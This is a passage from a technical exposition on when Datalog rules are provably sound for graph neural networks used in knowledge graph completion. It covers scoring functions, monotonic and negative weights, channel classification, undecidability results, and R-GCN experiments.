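In an invented example, a model's single layer gives each node two values. The first is 1 if the node has U1 and 0 otherwise, and the second is always 1. The RESCAL matrix for P2 has a single non-zero entry, a 1 in row 1 and column 2, so the score of P2(a, b) is the first value of a times the second value of b. The threshold is 0.5.

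| Case | Body dataset | Vectors | Score of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y differ | U1(a), P1(a, b) | a: (1, 1), b: (0, 1) | P2(a, b): 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x and y coincide | U1(a), P1(a, a) | a: (1, 1) | P2(a, a): 1 × 1 = 1 |

Both scores exceed the threshold, so the rule is sound. But the P1 fact contributes nothing to either score, which suggests that the shorter rule U1(x) → P2(x, y) is also sound. Its head variable y does not occur in the body, so y can stand for any constant in the dataset. Such rules help describe link prediction because the model scores every pair of constants, whether or not a fact connects them.

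The shorter rule needs a small change to the test. Its body gives only the fact U1(a), so if y stands for a different constant b, the graph has no node for b. Morris and colleagues therefore add a fact such as P1(c, b), where c is a new constant. This creates a node for b and makes b a neighbour of c, so the new edge can affect the vector of c but not that of b. In the example, b gets the vector (0, 1) and P2(a, b) scores 1. If y stands for a, the extra fact is P1(c, a) and P2(a, a) also scores 1, so the shorter rule is sound.

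The extra fact does not weaken the proof. If the rule matches a dataset D, the test and monotonicity show that the model predicts the head on D plus the extra fact. That fact leads from a new constant to an old one, so it does not change the vector of any constant in D, and the model must also predict the head on D alone. In a network that sends information along the edges instead of against them, the extra fact would have to point the other way.

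### What a score cannot detect

A score depends on two vectors, and the network computes each of them from the surroundings of one node. Nothing in the vectors records whether the two surroundings overlap. Consider the rule

parent(x, z) ∧ child(y, z) → grandparent(x, y)

which means that if x is a parent of z and y is a child of z, then x is a grandparent of y. In the dataset parent(Ann, Beth), child(Carl, Beth), the rule correctly makes Ann a grandparent of Carl. Now replace the second fact by child(Carl, Dora). Ann and Carl each still have one neighbour about whom nothing else is known, so their vectors stay the same, and so does the score of grandparent(Ann, Carl).

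For a monotonic max network with a monotonic scoring function, the grandparent rule can thus be sound only if a far broader rule is sound too:

parent(x, z1) ∧ child(y, z2) → grandparent(x, y)

The model would have to predict that everyone with a child is a grandparent of everyone with a parent. More generally, Morris and colleagues prove that each of these models is equivalent to a program of rules whose bodies consist of two separate trees, one rooted at x and the other at y. Any other sound rule is a special case of such a rule.

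Even the rule CapitalOf(x, y) → LocatedIn(x, y) has this problem, because a score cannot detect whether two constants share a fact. The body fact gives x a neighbour but adds no information about y. If the rule is sound, the model must therefore predict LocatedIn(x, y) for every capital x and every entity y in the dataset. With automatic reverse edges, it would still have to predict this for every capital x and every entity y that has a capital. The pair encoding avoids the problem because the pair's own vector contains the CapitalOf fact, but it cannot link constants that share no fact.

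Sum networks also have equivalent programs if the scoring function is RESCAL with non-negative entries or a special case of it, such as DistMult. How large a value in h must be to reach the threshold depends on the value in t that multiplies it, so Morris and colleagues assume the worst case. If the threshold is 1, the smallest non-zero matrix entry is 0.5 and the smallest non-zero value in any vector is 0.1, then a value of 20 is always enough, because 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1. Neighbours that would raise a value beyond 20 cannot change any prediction, so a finite number of neighbours is enough.

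### Rules that follow from the scoring function

Some rules are sound because of the scoring function alone. In DistMult, h_i r_i t_i equals t_i r_i h_i, so swapping the two entities never changes the score, and the model predicts P(a, b) exactly when it predicts P(b, a). If a rule A → P(x, y) is sound, so is A → P(y, x), whatever the network's weights and whether or not the model is monotonic.

DistMult's symmetry is useful for relations such as "sibling of" but harmful for most others. If a DistMult model returns every Author fact in its input, then Author(x, y) → Author(y, x) is sound for that model. Given that Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*, the model also derives that *The Idiot* wrote Dostoevsky. RESCAL can avoid this by using different values for M_ij and M_ji.

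With other scoring functions, such rules are sound only for some parameters. In TransE, if the vector for WrittenBy is the negative of the vector for Author, the score of WrittenBy(b, a) always equals that of Author(a, b). Every sound rule for Author then gives a sound rule for WrittenBy with the arguments swapped.

Morris and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that, for all possible vectors, whenever the scoring function accepts the links B1, ..., Bn, it also accepts H. If the rules A1 → B1, ..., An → Bn are sound and contain no inequalities, then A1 ∧ ... ∧ An → H is also sound. The step from B1, ..., Bn to H is a property of the scores, so it applies to links in the same output. Ordinary sound rules do not chain like this within a single run. This result can save some of the work of testing rules one by one.

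### Experiments with four scoring functions

Morris and colleagues trained two-layer max and sum networks with DistMult, RESCAL, TuckER and NAM. TuckER builds the matrices of all relations from a shared set of parameters, and NAM computes the score with another neural network. They trained a standard version of each model with unrestricted weights and a monotonic version in which they set every negative weight to 0 after each training step. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

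Three datasets were the first versions of the Freebase, NELL and WordNet benchmarks (fb237v1, nellv1 and WN18RRv1). The other three were WordNet datasets with *injected rules*, which are known rules whose consequences the dataset's creators had added to the data. WN-hier has rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), WN-sym has symmetry rules, and WN-cup_nmhier mixes ordinary Datalog rules with rules that require a fact to be absent.

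They then tested every rule with one or two body atoms, except on Freebase, where they tested only rules with one body atom. The variables in a rule with one body atom can be placed in five ways, so the 14 relations of NELL v1 give 14 × 14 × 5 = 980 such rules. Extraction took about two and a half minutes on average and just over three hours in the slowest case. The table shows some of the results for max networks.

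| Dataset | Scoring function | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, monotonic | Precision, monotonic | Sound one-atom rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | DistMult | 89.87% | 85.05% | 79.18% | 171 of 605 |
| WN-sym | RESCAL | 96.10% | 94.27% | 89.72% | 42 of 605 |
| WN-cup_nmhier | RESCAL | 77.98% | 73.21% | 75.91% | 31 of 605 |
| Freebase v1 | RESCAL | 58.80% | 91.00% | 96.72% | 4,797 of 162,000 |
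| WordNet v1 | RESCAL | 91.52% | 95.82% | 92.38% | 52 of 405 |
| NELL v1 | TuckER | 55.53% | 76.82% | 68.57% | 265 of 980 |
| NELL v1 | NAM | 65.53% | 53.24% | 51.69% | 970 of 980 |

On the datasets with injected rules, monotonic training usually lowered accuracy by a few points, and by much more with NAM. But with this training, many of the injected rules were sound, including 52% of them for DistMult on WN-hier and 92% for RESCAL on WN-sym.

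On Freebase, monotonic training raised RESCAL's accuracy from 58.8% to 91%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the restriction prevents overfitting. The standard model found 96.5% of the true links, but its precision was only 55%, so nearly half of the links it accepted were false. On the validation data, which Morris and colleagues used to choose the threshold, it had separated true from false links much better than the monotonic model. Part of the accuracy gap may therefore come from a threshold that did not suit the test data.

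Scoring functions also removed the main weakness of pair nodes on Freebase v1, where recall was 84.9% with RESCAL and 32.7% with the earlier max networks. On NELL v1, however, the earlier networks had an accuracy of 88.5%, and no monotonic model with a scoring function exceeded 83.1%. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies chose their false test links differently.

Networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many rules are sound for them. With DistMult on WN-sym, the monotonic max and sum networks had accuracies of 92.3% and 91.6%, but 88% of the injected rules were sound for the max networks and only 12% for the sum networks. DistMult is symmetric, so R(x, y) → R(y, x) is sound exactly when R(x, y) → R(x, y) is. The sum networks failed on most of these rules because they did not reliably return the links in their input.

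Some of the sound rules are absurd. Two examples come from a random sample of rules from the RESCAL models for Freebase. Under one, if a language is a country's official language, then the language is a county that contains itself. Under the other, if a sports position is linked to a team, then the position has lived in itself. Information travelled along the edges in these experiments, so the link gave the network no information about the position. A monotonic model for which this rule is sound must predict that every entity has lived in itself.

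The training method may have encouraged such predictions. For each true link, Morris and colleagues generated ten false ones by changing the relation and keeping the two entities. The training data therefore contained few false links between unrelated entities, or between an entity and itself. They had first tried changing the entities instead, but their standard models performed much worse that way.

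A large number of sound rules can also be a sign that a model predicts too many links. On NELL v1, 970 of the 980 one-atom rules were sound for the monotonic NAM model, as were 95% of the rules with two body atoms, because the model predicted nearly every link. It found every true link in the test data, but its precision was 51.69% on a test where about half of the links were true, so it also accepted about 93% of the false ones.

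The share of injected rules that are sound can be misleading in the same way. On WN-cup_nmhier, all the injected Datalog rules were sound for the monotonic sum network with NAM, but its accuracy was only 60%. The max network with RESCAL reached 73% accuracy, even though only 40% of the injected rules were sound for it.

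## Networks with negative weights

Unlike the training used for the monotonic models, ordinary training does not set negative weights to 0, so the resulting networks usually have many of them. Adding facts to the input of such a network may remove a prediction. Failing the finite test still proves that a rule is unsound, but passing it no longer proves that the rule is sound. For example, A(x) → U(x) passes the test for the 0.4k network but is unsound.

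In their 2024 paper on R-GCNs, Morris and colleagues show that the test still works for some rules, which they identify by examining output channels one at a time. A rule's head has one predicate, which corresponds to one output channel. If adding facts can never lower the value of the U channel, the test works for every rule with U in its head, even if adding facts can lower the values of other channels. The analysis needs only the network's weights. It covers sum networks whose activation functions never decrease and never output a negative number. With the pair encoding, binary predicates also have channels, so the analysis covers rules about links too.

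### Safe channels

A channel's *own weights* are its row of the matrix A, which multiplies the node's own vector. Its *neighbour weights* are its rows of the matrices B, one row for each colour.

Every input channel is *safe*. A channel in a later layer is safe if none of its weights is negative and all its weights from unsafe channels in the layer below are 0. Negative weights therefore do not affect a safe channel, either directly or through earlier layers. The proof that adding facts never lowers a value in a monotonic max-sum network also applies to safe channels, because only safe channels feed into them.

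This condition is easy to check but stricter than necessary, because two negative weights can cancel out. Suppose the first layer computes h = ReLU(1 − A) and the second computes U = ReLU(1 − h), using only the node's own values. Then U equals A at every node, and A(x) → U(x) is sound with a threshold of 0.5. Neither h nor U is safe, however. (A network that simply copies A does the same without negative weights, in line with the general result of Wałęga and Cuenca Grau.)

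### Stable, increasing and decreasing channels

A finer classification sorts channels by whether their values can rise or fall when facts are added. A *stable* channel's value never changes, an *increasing* channel's value never falls, and a *decreasing* channel's value never rises. All other channels are *undetermined*. Input channels count as increasing, because a new fact can only turn a 0 into a 1.

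In later layers, a channel is stable if its neighbour weights are all 0 and its own weights are 0 except those from stable channels. A channel that is not stable is increasing if its weights satisfy every row of this table:

| Type of channel in the layer below | Own weight from it | Neighbour weights from it |
|---|---|---|
| increasing | at least 0 | at least 0 |
| decreasing | at most 0 | 0 |
| stable | any | at least 0 |
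| undetermined | 0 | 0 |

For decreasing channels, swap "at least" and "at most" throughout.

The neighbour weights from decreasing channels have to be 0 because new facts can either lower or raise a sum over neighbours. They can lower it by lowering the value of an existing neighbour, and raise it by creating a new neighbour. This problem does not arise for a node's own vector, because each node has only one and new facts cannot add another.

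As an example, let the first layer compute four channels from a node's own labels A and B:

- channel 1 is A, which is increasing
- channel 2 is ReLU(A − B), which is undetermined
- channel 3 is ReLU(1 − A), which is decreasing
- channel 4 is always 1, which is stable

The next layer has no neighbour weights, only the own weights below. The first four rows are an example matrix from Morris and colleagues, and the fifth is added here.

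| Row | From channel 1 | From channel 2 | From channel 3 | From channel 4 | Type of the new channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | increasing |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | undetermined |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | undetermined |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | decreasing |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | stable |

In row 1, new facts can raise channel 1 and lower channel 3, and both changes raise the result. The −2 multiplies a constant, so it doesn't affect the direction. Row 2 is undetermined because it has a nonzero weight from an undetermined channel. In row 3, channel 1 can raise the result while channel 3 lowers it. The signs of the weights in row 4 make it a decreasing channel, and row 5 depends only on a constant.

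The classification uses only the signs of the weights, so it can miss monotonic behaviour. In row 3, channels 1 and 3 always add up to 1, because one is A and the other is 1 − A. The new value before adding the bias is therefore always 3, but the channel is still classified as undetermined.

### Where the finite test still works

The finite test remains valid for increasing and stable output channels, and therefore for safe channels, which are always one or the other. The original proof uses monotonicity only in its last step, which adds the rest of the dataset. That step requires only that the head's value not fall, which holds for an increasing or stable channel whatever happens elsewhere in the network.

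Tracing the definition of a stable output channel back to the input shows that the channel depends only on biases, so it has the same value at every constant in every dataset. If this value reaches the threshold, the network predicts the channel's predicate for every constant, and all rules with that predicate in the head are sound; otherwise, none of these rules are sound.

If the output channel for U is decreasing, the rules with head U(x) are also either all sound or all unsound. Suppose one such rule is sound. For any constant a in any dataset, we can add facts that make the rule's body true with a for x, and the network must predict U(a) on the larger dataset. The added facts cannot have raised the channel's value, so the network must also predict U(a) on the original dataset. The network therefore predicts U for every constant, which makes every rule with head U(x) sound.

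For undetermined channels, the test can refute a rule but not prove it sound. Consider two one-layer networks with a threshold of 0.5, in which B is a label of the node itself:

- U(v) = ReLU( A(v) − 0.4 B(v) )
- U(v) = ReLU( A(v) − 0.6 B(v) )

Both networks give U(a) the value 1 on the body dataset A(a), so A(x) → U(x) passes the test for both. Adding B(a) lowers the value to 0.6 in the first network and 0.4 in the second. The rule is sound for the first network but not the second.

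### Channels for which no rule is sound

A negative neighbour weight can lower a node's value more than a negative own weight can, because a node can have any number of neighbours and the sum includes all of them. Morris and colleagues use this to identify output channels for which every rule is unsound.

An output channel p of a network with L layers is *unbounded* if there are a vector y_0 of zeros and ones and a sequence of colours c_1, ..., c_L such that

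y_ℓ = ReLU( B_ℓ^{c_ℓ} y_{ℓ−1} ) for ℓ = 1, ..., L − 1, and

( B_L^{c_L} y_{L−1} )[p] < 0.

Here [p] denotes channel p. The vector y_0 describes one node's labels, and the formula tracks that node's contribution along a chain of L edges. It omits the biases and own weights, which do not matter once the contribution is large enough.

The theorem is that no rule whose head belongs to an unbounded channel is sound. It has two assumptions besides sum aggregation:

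- Every layer before the last uses ReLU. With an activation function that cannot exceed 1, the contribution would stop growing.
- The activation function of the last layer can output some number below the threshold. This excludes networks that predict everything.

To prove it, take any rule with head U(x), where U is the predicate of an unbounded channel p. Build the body dataset in which every variable has its own constant, with a for x. All inequalities in the body are then true. Now choose new constants b_1, ..., b_{L−1} and e_1, ..., e_d, and add these facts, writing c(a, b) for a fact whose predicate has colour c:

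- the chain c_L(a, b_{L−1}), c_{L−1}(b_{L−1}, b_{L−2}), ..., c_2(b_2, b_1)
- the d facts c_1(b_1, e_1), ..., c_1(b_1, e_d)
- for every e_j, the unary facts that y_0 specifies

The constants e_1 to e_d are d copies of one node at the far end of the chain. In a one-layer network the chain is empty, and the copies are neighbours of a. As in the layer formula, c(a, b) makes b a neighbour of a. The proof then traces the copies' contribution back to a.

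1. The constant b_1 has no unary facts, so its vector starts with zeros, and its only neighbours are the copies. Before the activation function, each of its channels is a bias plus d times a fixed number, which is the corresponding entry of B_1^{c_1} y_0. If that number is positive, ReLU eventually leaves the sum alone as d grows. If it is negative, ReLU eventually gives 0, and if it is 0, d has no effect. So for large enough d, the vector of b_1 after layer 1 is g_1 + d·y_1, where g_1 does not depend on d.
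2. The only neighbour of b_2 is b_1. The copies are two edges away from b_2, so its own vector after layer 1 does not depend on d. By the same three cases, its vector after layer 2 is g_2 + d·y_2 for large enough d. This continues along the chain up to b_{L−1}.
3. In the last layer, the value of channel p at a, before the activation function, is a constant plus d·( B_L^{c_L} y_{L−1} )[p]. The constant includes the contributions of a itself and of its neighbours in the body dataset. None of these depends on d, because the copies are at least L edges away and only L − 1 layers have run.
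4. The number that multiplies d is negative, so raising d pushes the sum as low as one likes. At some point the final value falls below the threshold, and the network does not predict U(a). The rule still derives U(a), because its body facts are all in the dataset.

The 0.4k network has one layer. Let y_0 have a 1 for B and zeros elsewhere, and let c_1 be the colour of R. The coefficient of d is then −0.4, so U is unbounded. If we start from A(a), setting d = 2 gives the earlier counterexample to A(x) → U(x). Two copies also refute every other rule with head U, because U(a) can never exceed 1 − 0.4d.

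With two layers, biases can increase the number of neighbours needed for the effect but cannot prevent it. In another invented network, the first layer copies A and computes h as ReLU(d/2 − 1), where d is the node's number of R-neighbours with B. The second layer computes U as ReLU(A − 0.25s), where s is the sum of h over the node's S-neighbours. The threshold is 0.5. A dataset with A(a), S(a, b_1) and enough R-neighbours of b_1 with B refutes A(x) → U(x).

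| d | h at b_1 | U at a | Network predicts U(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | yes |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.375 | no |

For d ≥ 2, h at b_1 is −1 + 0.5d, which agrees with step 1 of the proof. The counterexample dataset has 16 facts, so a tester trying small datasets could easily miss it.

Every unbounded channel is decreasing or undetermined. The vector y_{L−1} has no negative entries, so the last product can be negative only if the channel has a negative neighbour weight, which increasing and stable channels never have. But not every decreasing or undetermined channel is unbounded. For example, the network that computes A(v) − 0.4 B(v) from a node's own labels has no neighbour weights, so its undetermined U channel is not unbounded. Neither the finite test nor the theorem decides every rule for such a channel. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues,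 hardly any output channels were of this kind.

### Searching for unbounded channels

In a one-layer network, an output channel is unbounded exactly when one of its neighbour weights is negative. With more layers, testing whether a channel is unbounded requires a search for a suitable vector y_0 and sequence of colours. There are 2^δ × C^L combinations for δ input channels, C colours and L layers, and checking each one takes only a few matrix multiplications.

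For one of the WordNet datasets with 11 relations, a two-layer network with the pair encoding has 11 channels and four colours. This gives 32,768 combinations, so a computer can try them all. For Freebase v1, which has 180 relations, there are over 10⁵⁵ combinations. Morris and colleagues therefore tried 1,000 random combinations for each trained network.

Random sampling can miss an unbounded channel but never labels a channel unbounded by mistake. Any sampled combination that makes the last product negative proves that the channel is unbounded, and the construction above turns it into a counterexample for any rule with that head. If 1% of all combinations make the product negative, the chance that 1,000 samples miss them all is about 0.004%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 90%. The other classes require no sampling because they can be computed directly from the signs of the weights.

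### Is there a test for all weights?

For some common architectures, no algorithm can decide soundness for every network. This follows from work on a simpler problem, *satisfiability*, which is whether any graph has a node that a given network accepts, meaning that one chosen output channel reaches the threshold there. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, studied this problem for sum networks with rational weights of either sign. Whether satisfiability is decidable depends on the activation function and on which nodes contribute to a node's new vector. A *truncated ReLU* is a ReLU that outputs 1 for every input above 1.

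| Nodes that contribute | Truncated ReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| neighbours along outgoing edges | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| neighbours in both directions | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| neighbours along outgoing edges, and all nodes of the graph | open | undecidable |
| neighbours in both directions, and all nodes of the graph | undecidable | undecidable |

An algorithm can solve a PSPACE-complete problem using polynomial memory, but perhaps not in polynomial time. A NEXP-complete problem is also solvable, but provably not in polynomial time. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that gives the right answer on every input.

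The undecidability carries over to soundness by a short argument. Given a ReLU network M, build a network N in the following way:

1. Add a new input label A that has no influence on M's calculation.
2. Add layers that reverse M's answer, so that U is 1 where M rejects a node and 0 where M accepts it. This is possible because all values that M can compute have a common denominator. There is therefore a gap just below the threshold, and two more ReLU layers are enough to separate the two cases.

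The rule A(x) → U(x) is sound for N exactly when M accepts no node of any graph, so an algorithm that decided soundness for all such networks would also decide satisfiability. The second row of the table covers the common practice of automatically adding the reverse of every relation. Soundness is therefore undecidable for ReLU networks with sum aggregation and these reverse edges, even for a rule with one body atom.

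The decidable cases also carry over, at least for graphs with one kind of edge and tree-like rules without inequalities. A network can compute both U and whether the body of such a rule is true at a node. Deciding soundness then means checking whether any node of any graph makes the body true while U stays below the threshold, in which case the rule is unsound.

Truncated ReLU makes the problem easier because, when the weights are rational, it leaves only finitely many possible values. With a single weight of 1/k, a sum over neighbours can only give 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If one of the weights is √2, even a truncated ReLU can produce infinitely many values. Benedikt and colleagues also prove that a satisfiable network of this kind with L layers accepts the root of some tree of height at most L, where the number of children per node is at most exponential in the length of the network's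 description. This limits the size of the smallest counterexample, so testing all datasets up to that size would take finite time, but far too long to be practical.

ReLU has no upper limit, so one layer can pass on an exact count and the next can compare it with others. For example, a ReLU network can decide whether a node has as many two-step paths to green nodes as to blue nodes. Benedikt and colleagues prove that no truncated-ReLU network that aggregates only over neighbours can do this for graphs of every size. *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions* (Barceló, Geerts and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU networks can compute more numerical functions than truncated-ReLU networks, even if the truncated networks may also have layers without an activation function.

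A proof can still be possible for a particular network, even though the general problem is undecidable. The finite test works for an increasing channel, and the theorem decides the soundness of every rule for an unbounded one. Another option is to consider only datasets in which each constant has at most k neighbours. Up to renaming of constants, a node then has only finitely many possible neighbourhoods within L steps. Running the network on all of them, together with the possible matches of the rule, decides whether the rule holds on every dataset within the limit. This works for any weights and any aggregation, but the number of cases grows very quickly with k, and some entities in a knowledge graph have thousands of neighbours.

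### Max networks and rules with negation

Networks with max aggregation are easier to analyse, even with negative weights. Consider the network that computes

U(v) = ReLU( A(v) − 0.6m ),

where m is the largest B value among the R-neighbours of v, or 0 if there are none. The threshold is again 0.5. One neighbour with B lowers U from 1 to 0.4, so no Datalog rule with head U is sound. With a weight of −0.4, as in the earlier example, A(x) → U(x) would be sound. In a one-layer sum network, any negative neighbour weight rules out sound rules, whatever its size. In a max network the size matters.

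Soundness is decidable for max networks with any weights, because every unsound rule has a counterexample whose size is limited by the rule and the network. To build it from any given counterexample, we keep the constants that the rule matches, all their unary facts, and the links in the rule's body. We then trace the largest values back through the L layers, as in the construction of tree-like rules, and keep a fresh copy of each neighbour they come from. Every maximum that affects the prediction stays the same, so the smaller dataset is also a counterexample. This leaves finitely many datasets to test, although usually far too many in practice.

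Even when no ordinary Datalog rule is sound, rules with negation can describe a max network exactly. The network with weight −0.6 predicts U for the constants that have A and no R-neighbour with B. Two rules express this:

- R(x, y) ∧ B(y) → V(x)
- A(x) ∧ not V(x) → U(x)

The condition "not V(x)" is true if V(x) has not been derived so far (*negation as failure*), so the first rule has to run before the second. The auxiliary predicate V is necessary because a single rule with the body A(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ not B(y) would apply to any constant that has A and at least one neighbour without B.

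*Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) proves that every max network, whatever its weights and activation function, has an equivalent program of this kind. The proof starts from the fact that each channel has only finitely many possible values at every layer, because the input values are 0 and 1 and a maximum is always one of the neighbours' values.

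The program has an auxiliary predicate for each of these values. One kind of auxiliary fact means that a given channel has the value α at the constant a after a given layer. Another means that a has some neighbour with that value. A rule can require a neighbour with α and use "not" to exclude neighbours with any larger value, which expresses that α is the largest value among the neighbours. The program runs for L + 2 rounds, one for the encoding, one for each layer and one for the decoding. Its result is exactly T_N(D) for every dataset D.

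Such programs can be enormous. With ten unary and three binary predicates, the construction gives each channel of the first layer about a trillion rules, one for every combination of the node's own labels and its neighbours' maxima. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau therefore also give an algorithm that explains one prediction at a time, using only the relevant rules. They report competitive accuracy on knowledge graph completion. If all the weights are non-negative and the activation and classification functions never decrease, one can eliminate the negation and obtain an ordinary Datalog program.

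## Accurate networks with no sound rules: the R-GCN experiments

In the same 2024 paper, Morris and colleagues trained R-GCNs and searched them for unbounded channels. With ordinary training, every output channel of every R-GCN was unbounded. They concluded that no Datalog rule was sound for any of these networks, although some classified more than 99% of the test facts correctly.

### Datasets with known rules

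Each network had two layers with sum aggregation, ReLU and biases, and its hidden layer had twice as many channels as its input. The pair encoding let the networks predict links. Morris and colleagues trained each network with ten random seeds, chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on validation data, and averaged the results. They used 1,000 random combinations of labels and colours to search each network for unbounded channels, and tested short rules for every stable or increasing channel.

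Three of the datasets were the benchmarks Freebase v1, NELL v1 and WordNet v1. Nobody knows exactly which rules the facts in these benchmarks follow, so it is hard to tell which rules a network ought to have learned. The other datasets came from LogInfer, a framework for injecting known rules into an existing knowledge graph, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023. Morris and colleagues injected rules of four patterns into larger Freebase and WordNet datasets:

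| Pattern | Form of the rules |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | R(x, y) → S(x, y) |
| Symmetry | R(x, y) → R(y, x) |
| Cup | T(w, x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) → P(x, y) |
| Non-monotonic hierarchy | R(x, y) ∧ not S(y, z) → T(x, y) |

The condition "not S(y, z)" means y has no S-link to anything. Adding the fact S(b, c) can therefore invalidate the conclusion T(a, b), which cannot happen with an ordinary Datalog rule.

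In two other datasets, called super-hierarchy, Morris and colleagues added far more conclusions of hierarchy rules, so that most true facts followed from very simple rules. They wanted these rules to be as easy as possible to learn.

The false facts came from replacing the predicate of a true fact and keeping its two entities. Replacing an entity would have inflated accuracy, because a network with the pair encoding automatically rejects any link between two entities that share no input fact.

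### Near-perfect accuracy without sound rules

For comparison, Morris and colleagues trained a monotonic version of each network, the MGCN, by keeping its weights non-negative. The table shows the datasets that contain only monotonic injected rules.

| Dataset | Accuracy, R-GCN | Accuracy, MGCN | Injected rules sound for the MGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN-sym | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
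| WN-superhier | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB-hier | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| FB-sym | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| FB-superhier | 98.87% | 99.67% | 52% |

None of the injected rules was sound for any R-GCN. Morris and colleagues found this very surprising, especially for WN-superhier, and questioned whether accuracy is a useful measure for models that complete knowledge graphs.

On WN-superhier, the two kinds of network were almost equally accurate, yet nearly all the injected rules were sound for the MGCN and none were sound for the R-GCN. Fitting the data accurately therefore did not require a network without sound rules. The R-GCN had the lower training loss on all six datasets, and on WN-superhier its loss was only about a fifth of the MGCN's. Negative weights allowed it to fit the training facts more closely, but this improved test accuracy only on WN-hier, by 0.12 points. The loss measures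 predictions on the training data and does not favour weights that would also keep those predictions on other graphs.

### How much accuracy sound rules cost

An MGCN cannot learn a rule with a negated condition. Morris and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise, in which only some of the output channels have to be monotonic. They call these networks R-0, R-25 and R-50. After each pass through the training data, the procedure for R-X does the following:

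1. Find the smallest cut-off τ such that, if all matrix weights between −τ and τ were 0, more than X% of the output channels would be stable or increasing.
2. Set those weights to 0 and continue training.

Small weights are removed first because they affect the output least. The WordNet datasets with injected rules have 11 output channels, so R-0 needs at least one stable or increasing channel, R-25 at least three and R-50 at least six. The trained networks had almost exactly these minimums. On the Freebase datasets, which have many more predicates, repeating step 1 throughout training was too slow.

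The next table shows the results for WN-hier_nmhier, a WordNet dataset with both ordinary and non-monotonic hierarchy rules. The last three columns cover only the ordinary injected rules.

| Training | Accuracy | Unbounded channels | Sound | Fail on a body dataset | Head channel unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 89.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| R-0 | 79.48% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
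| R-25 | 71.13% | 73% | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| R-50 | 69.59% | 45% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| MGCN | 66.87% | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Each step towards monotonicity lowered the accuracy, and each step after R-0 made more of the injected rules sound. On WN-cup_nmhier, which combines cup rules with non-monotonic ones, accuracy similarly fell from 83.32% for the R-GCN to 62.74% for the MGCN, while the share of sound rules rose from 0% to 50%. The MGCN found 85% of the true facts in this dataset, but only 59% of its predictions were true. Morris and colleagues explain that it had learned the non-monotonic rules without their negated conditions.

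The compromise often made the wrong channels monotonic. In both mixed datasets, a single predicate was the head of all the ordinary injected rules, and the other ten were heads of non-monotonic rules. Ideally, R-0 would make only that one predicate's channel monotonic. It never did so in 20 runs across the two datasets, and R-50 made the right channel monotonic in only nine of 20. Choosing channels at random would have succeeded in about two and eleven runs, respectively. The procedure tends to select channels whose troublesome weights are small, which need not be the channels whose predicates follow Datalog rules. It also applies one cut-off to the whole network and so deletes weights that other channels may need. This may be why R-0 lost almost ten points of accuracy while making only one channel monotonic.

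On the ordinary benchmarks, sound rules had no such price:

| Training | Accuracy on NELL v1 | Sound rules with one and two body atoms | Accuracy on WordNet v1 | Sound rules with one and two body atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 60.40% | 0 and 0 | 94.00% | 0 and 0 |
| R-0 | 61.24% | 0 and 10 | 94.52% | 0 and 16 |
| R-25 | 67.35% | 6 and 799 | 94.09% | 3 and 293 |
| R-50 | 71.53% | 9 and 1,055 | 95.15% | 3 and 222 |
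| MGCN | 91.94% | 26 and 3,300 | 95.18% | 7 and 681 |

On Freebase v1, the MGCN was also more accurate than the R-GCN (74.95% against 68.4%). But these differences are weak evidence of how well each network learned. For most pairs in the validation data, no input fact contained both entities, which left few examples for choosing a threshold. On the NELL validation data, the R-GCN separated true from false facts slightly better than the MGCN, so an unsuitable threshold probably explains much of the 32-point gap on the test data.

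### Two ways for an injected rule to fail

A rule can fail on a body dataset, which contains only the rule's conditions, but a rule whose head channel is unbounded may fail only on a dataset with many additional facts.

The three shares in each row of the WN-hier_nmhier table add up to 100%, so a rule whose head channel is unbounded counts only in the last column. The 0% in the R-GCN's "Fail on a body dataset" column therefore doesn't show that the network passed those tests. Running the trained R-GCN on the body datasets of the injected rules would show whether it does. Failure would suggest that the network had not learned a rule even in its simplest case, while success would suggest that it had learned the rule but that other facts could override it.

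For ten of the 11 predicates in the mixed datasets, an unbounded channel is not a fault. If T(a, b) holds only when b has no S-link, a network that has learned this should stop predicting T(a, b) once S(b, c) is added to the data. No Datalog rule with head T could then be sound for that network.

The MGCNs on Freebase give better evidence that a network can be accurate even when many rules are unsound for it. On FB-superhier, the MGCN had an accuracy of 99.67%, but 48% of the injected rules failed on a body dataset. A hierarchy rule has only two body datasets, R(a, b) and R(a, a), each a single fact, so refuting these rules doesn't require a large or strange neighbourhood.

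However, a lone fact is also unusual. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that FB15k-237, the dataset into which Morris and colleagues injected the rules, has 14,541 entities and 272,115 training facts. An entity therefore occurs in about 37 facts on average. In a monotonic network, these other facts can raise the value of S(a, b) but never lower it, so a value that is too low on R(a, b) alone may still reach the threshold in the real graph. Such a network has learned that R is evidence for S but needs further evidence to predict S(a, b).

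### Counterexamples that a dataset can produce

The theorem on unbounded channels applies to networks that may receive any coloured graph. The networks in these experiments receive only graphs from the pair encoding, which do not include some of the theorem's counterexamples.

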